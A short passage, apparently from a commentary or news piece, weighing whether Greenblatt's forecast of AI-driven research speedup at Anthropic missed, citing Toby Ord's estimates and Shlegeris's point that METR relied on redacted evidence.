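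Greenblatt may have been less wrong than he thinks. Toby Ord argues that without a one-off boost from Mythos, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. AI's own contribution would then be a speedup of about 1.3 times, at the top of Greenblatt's range. Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence rather than the scores. How badly Greenblatt's forecast missed therefore depends on evidence he hasn't seen, and on whether he was predicting the total speedup or only AI's share of it.
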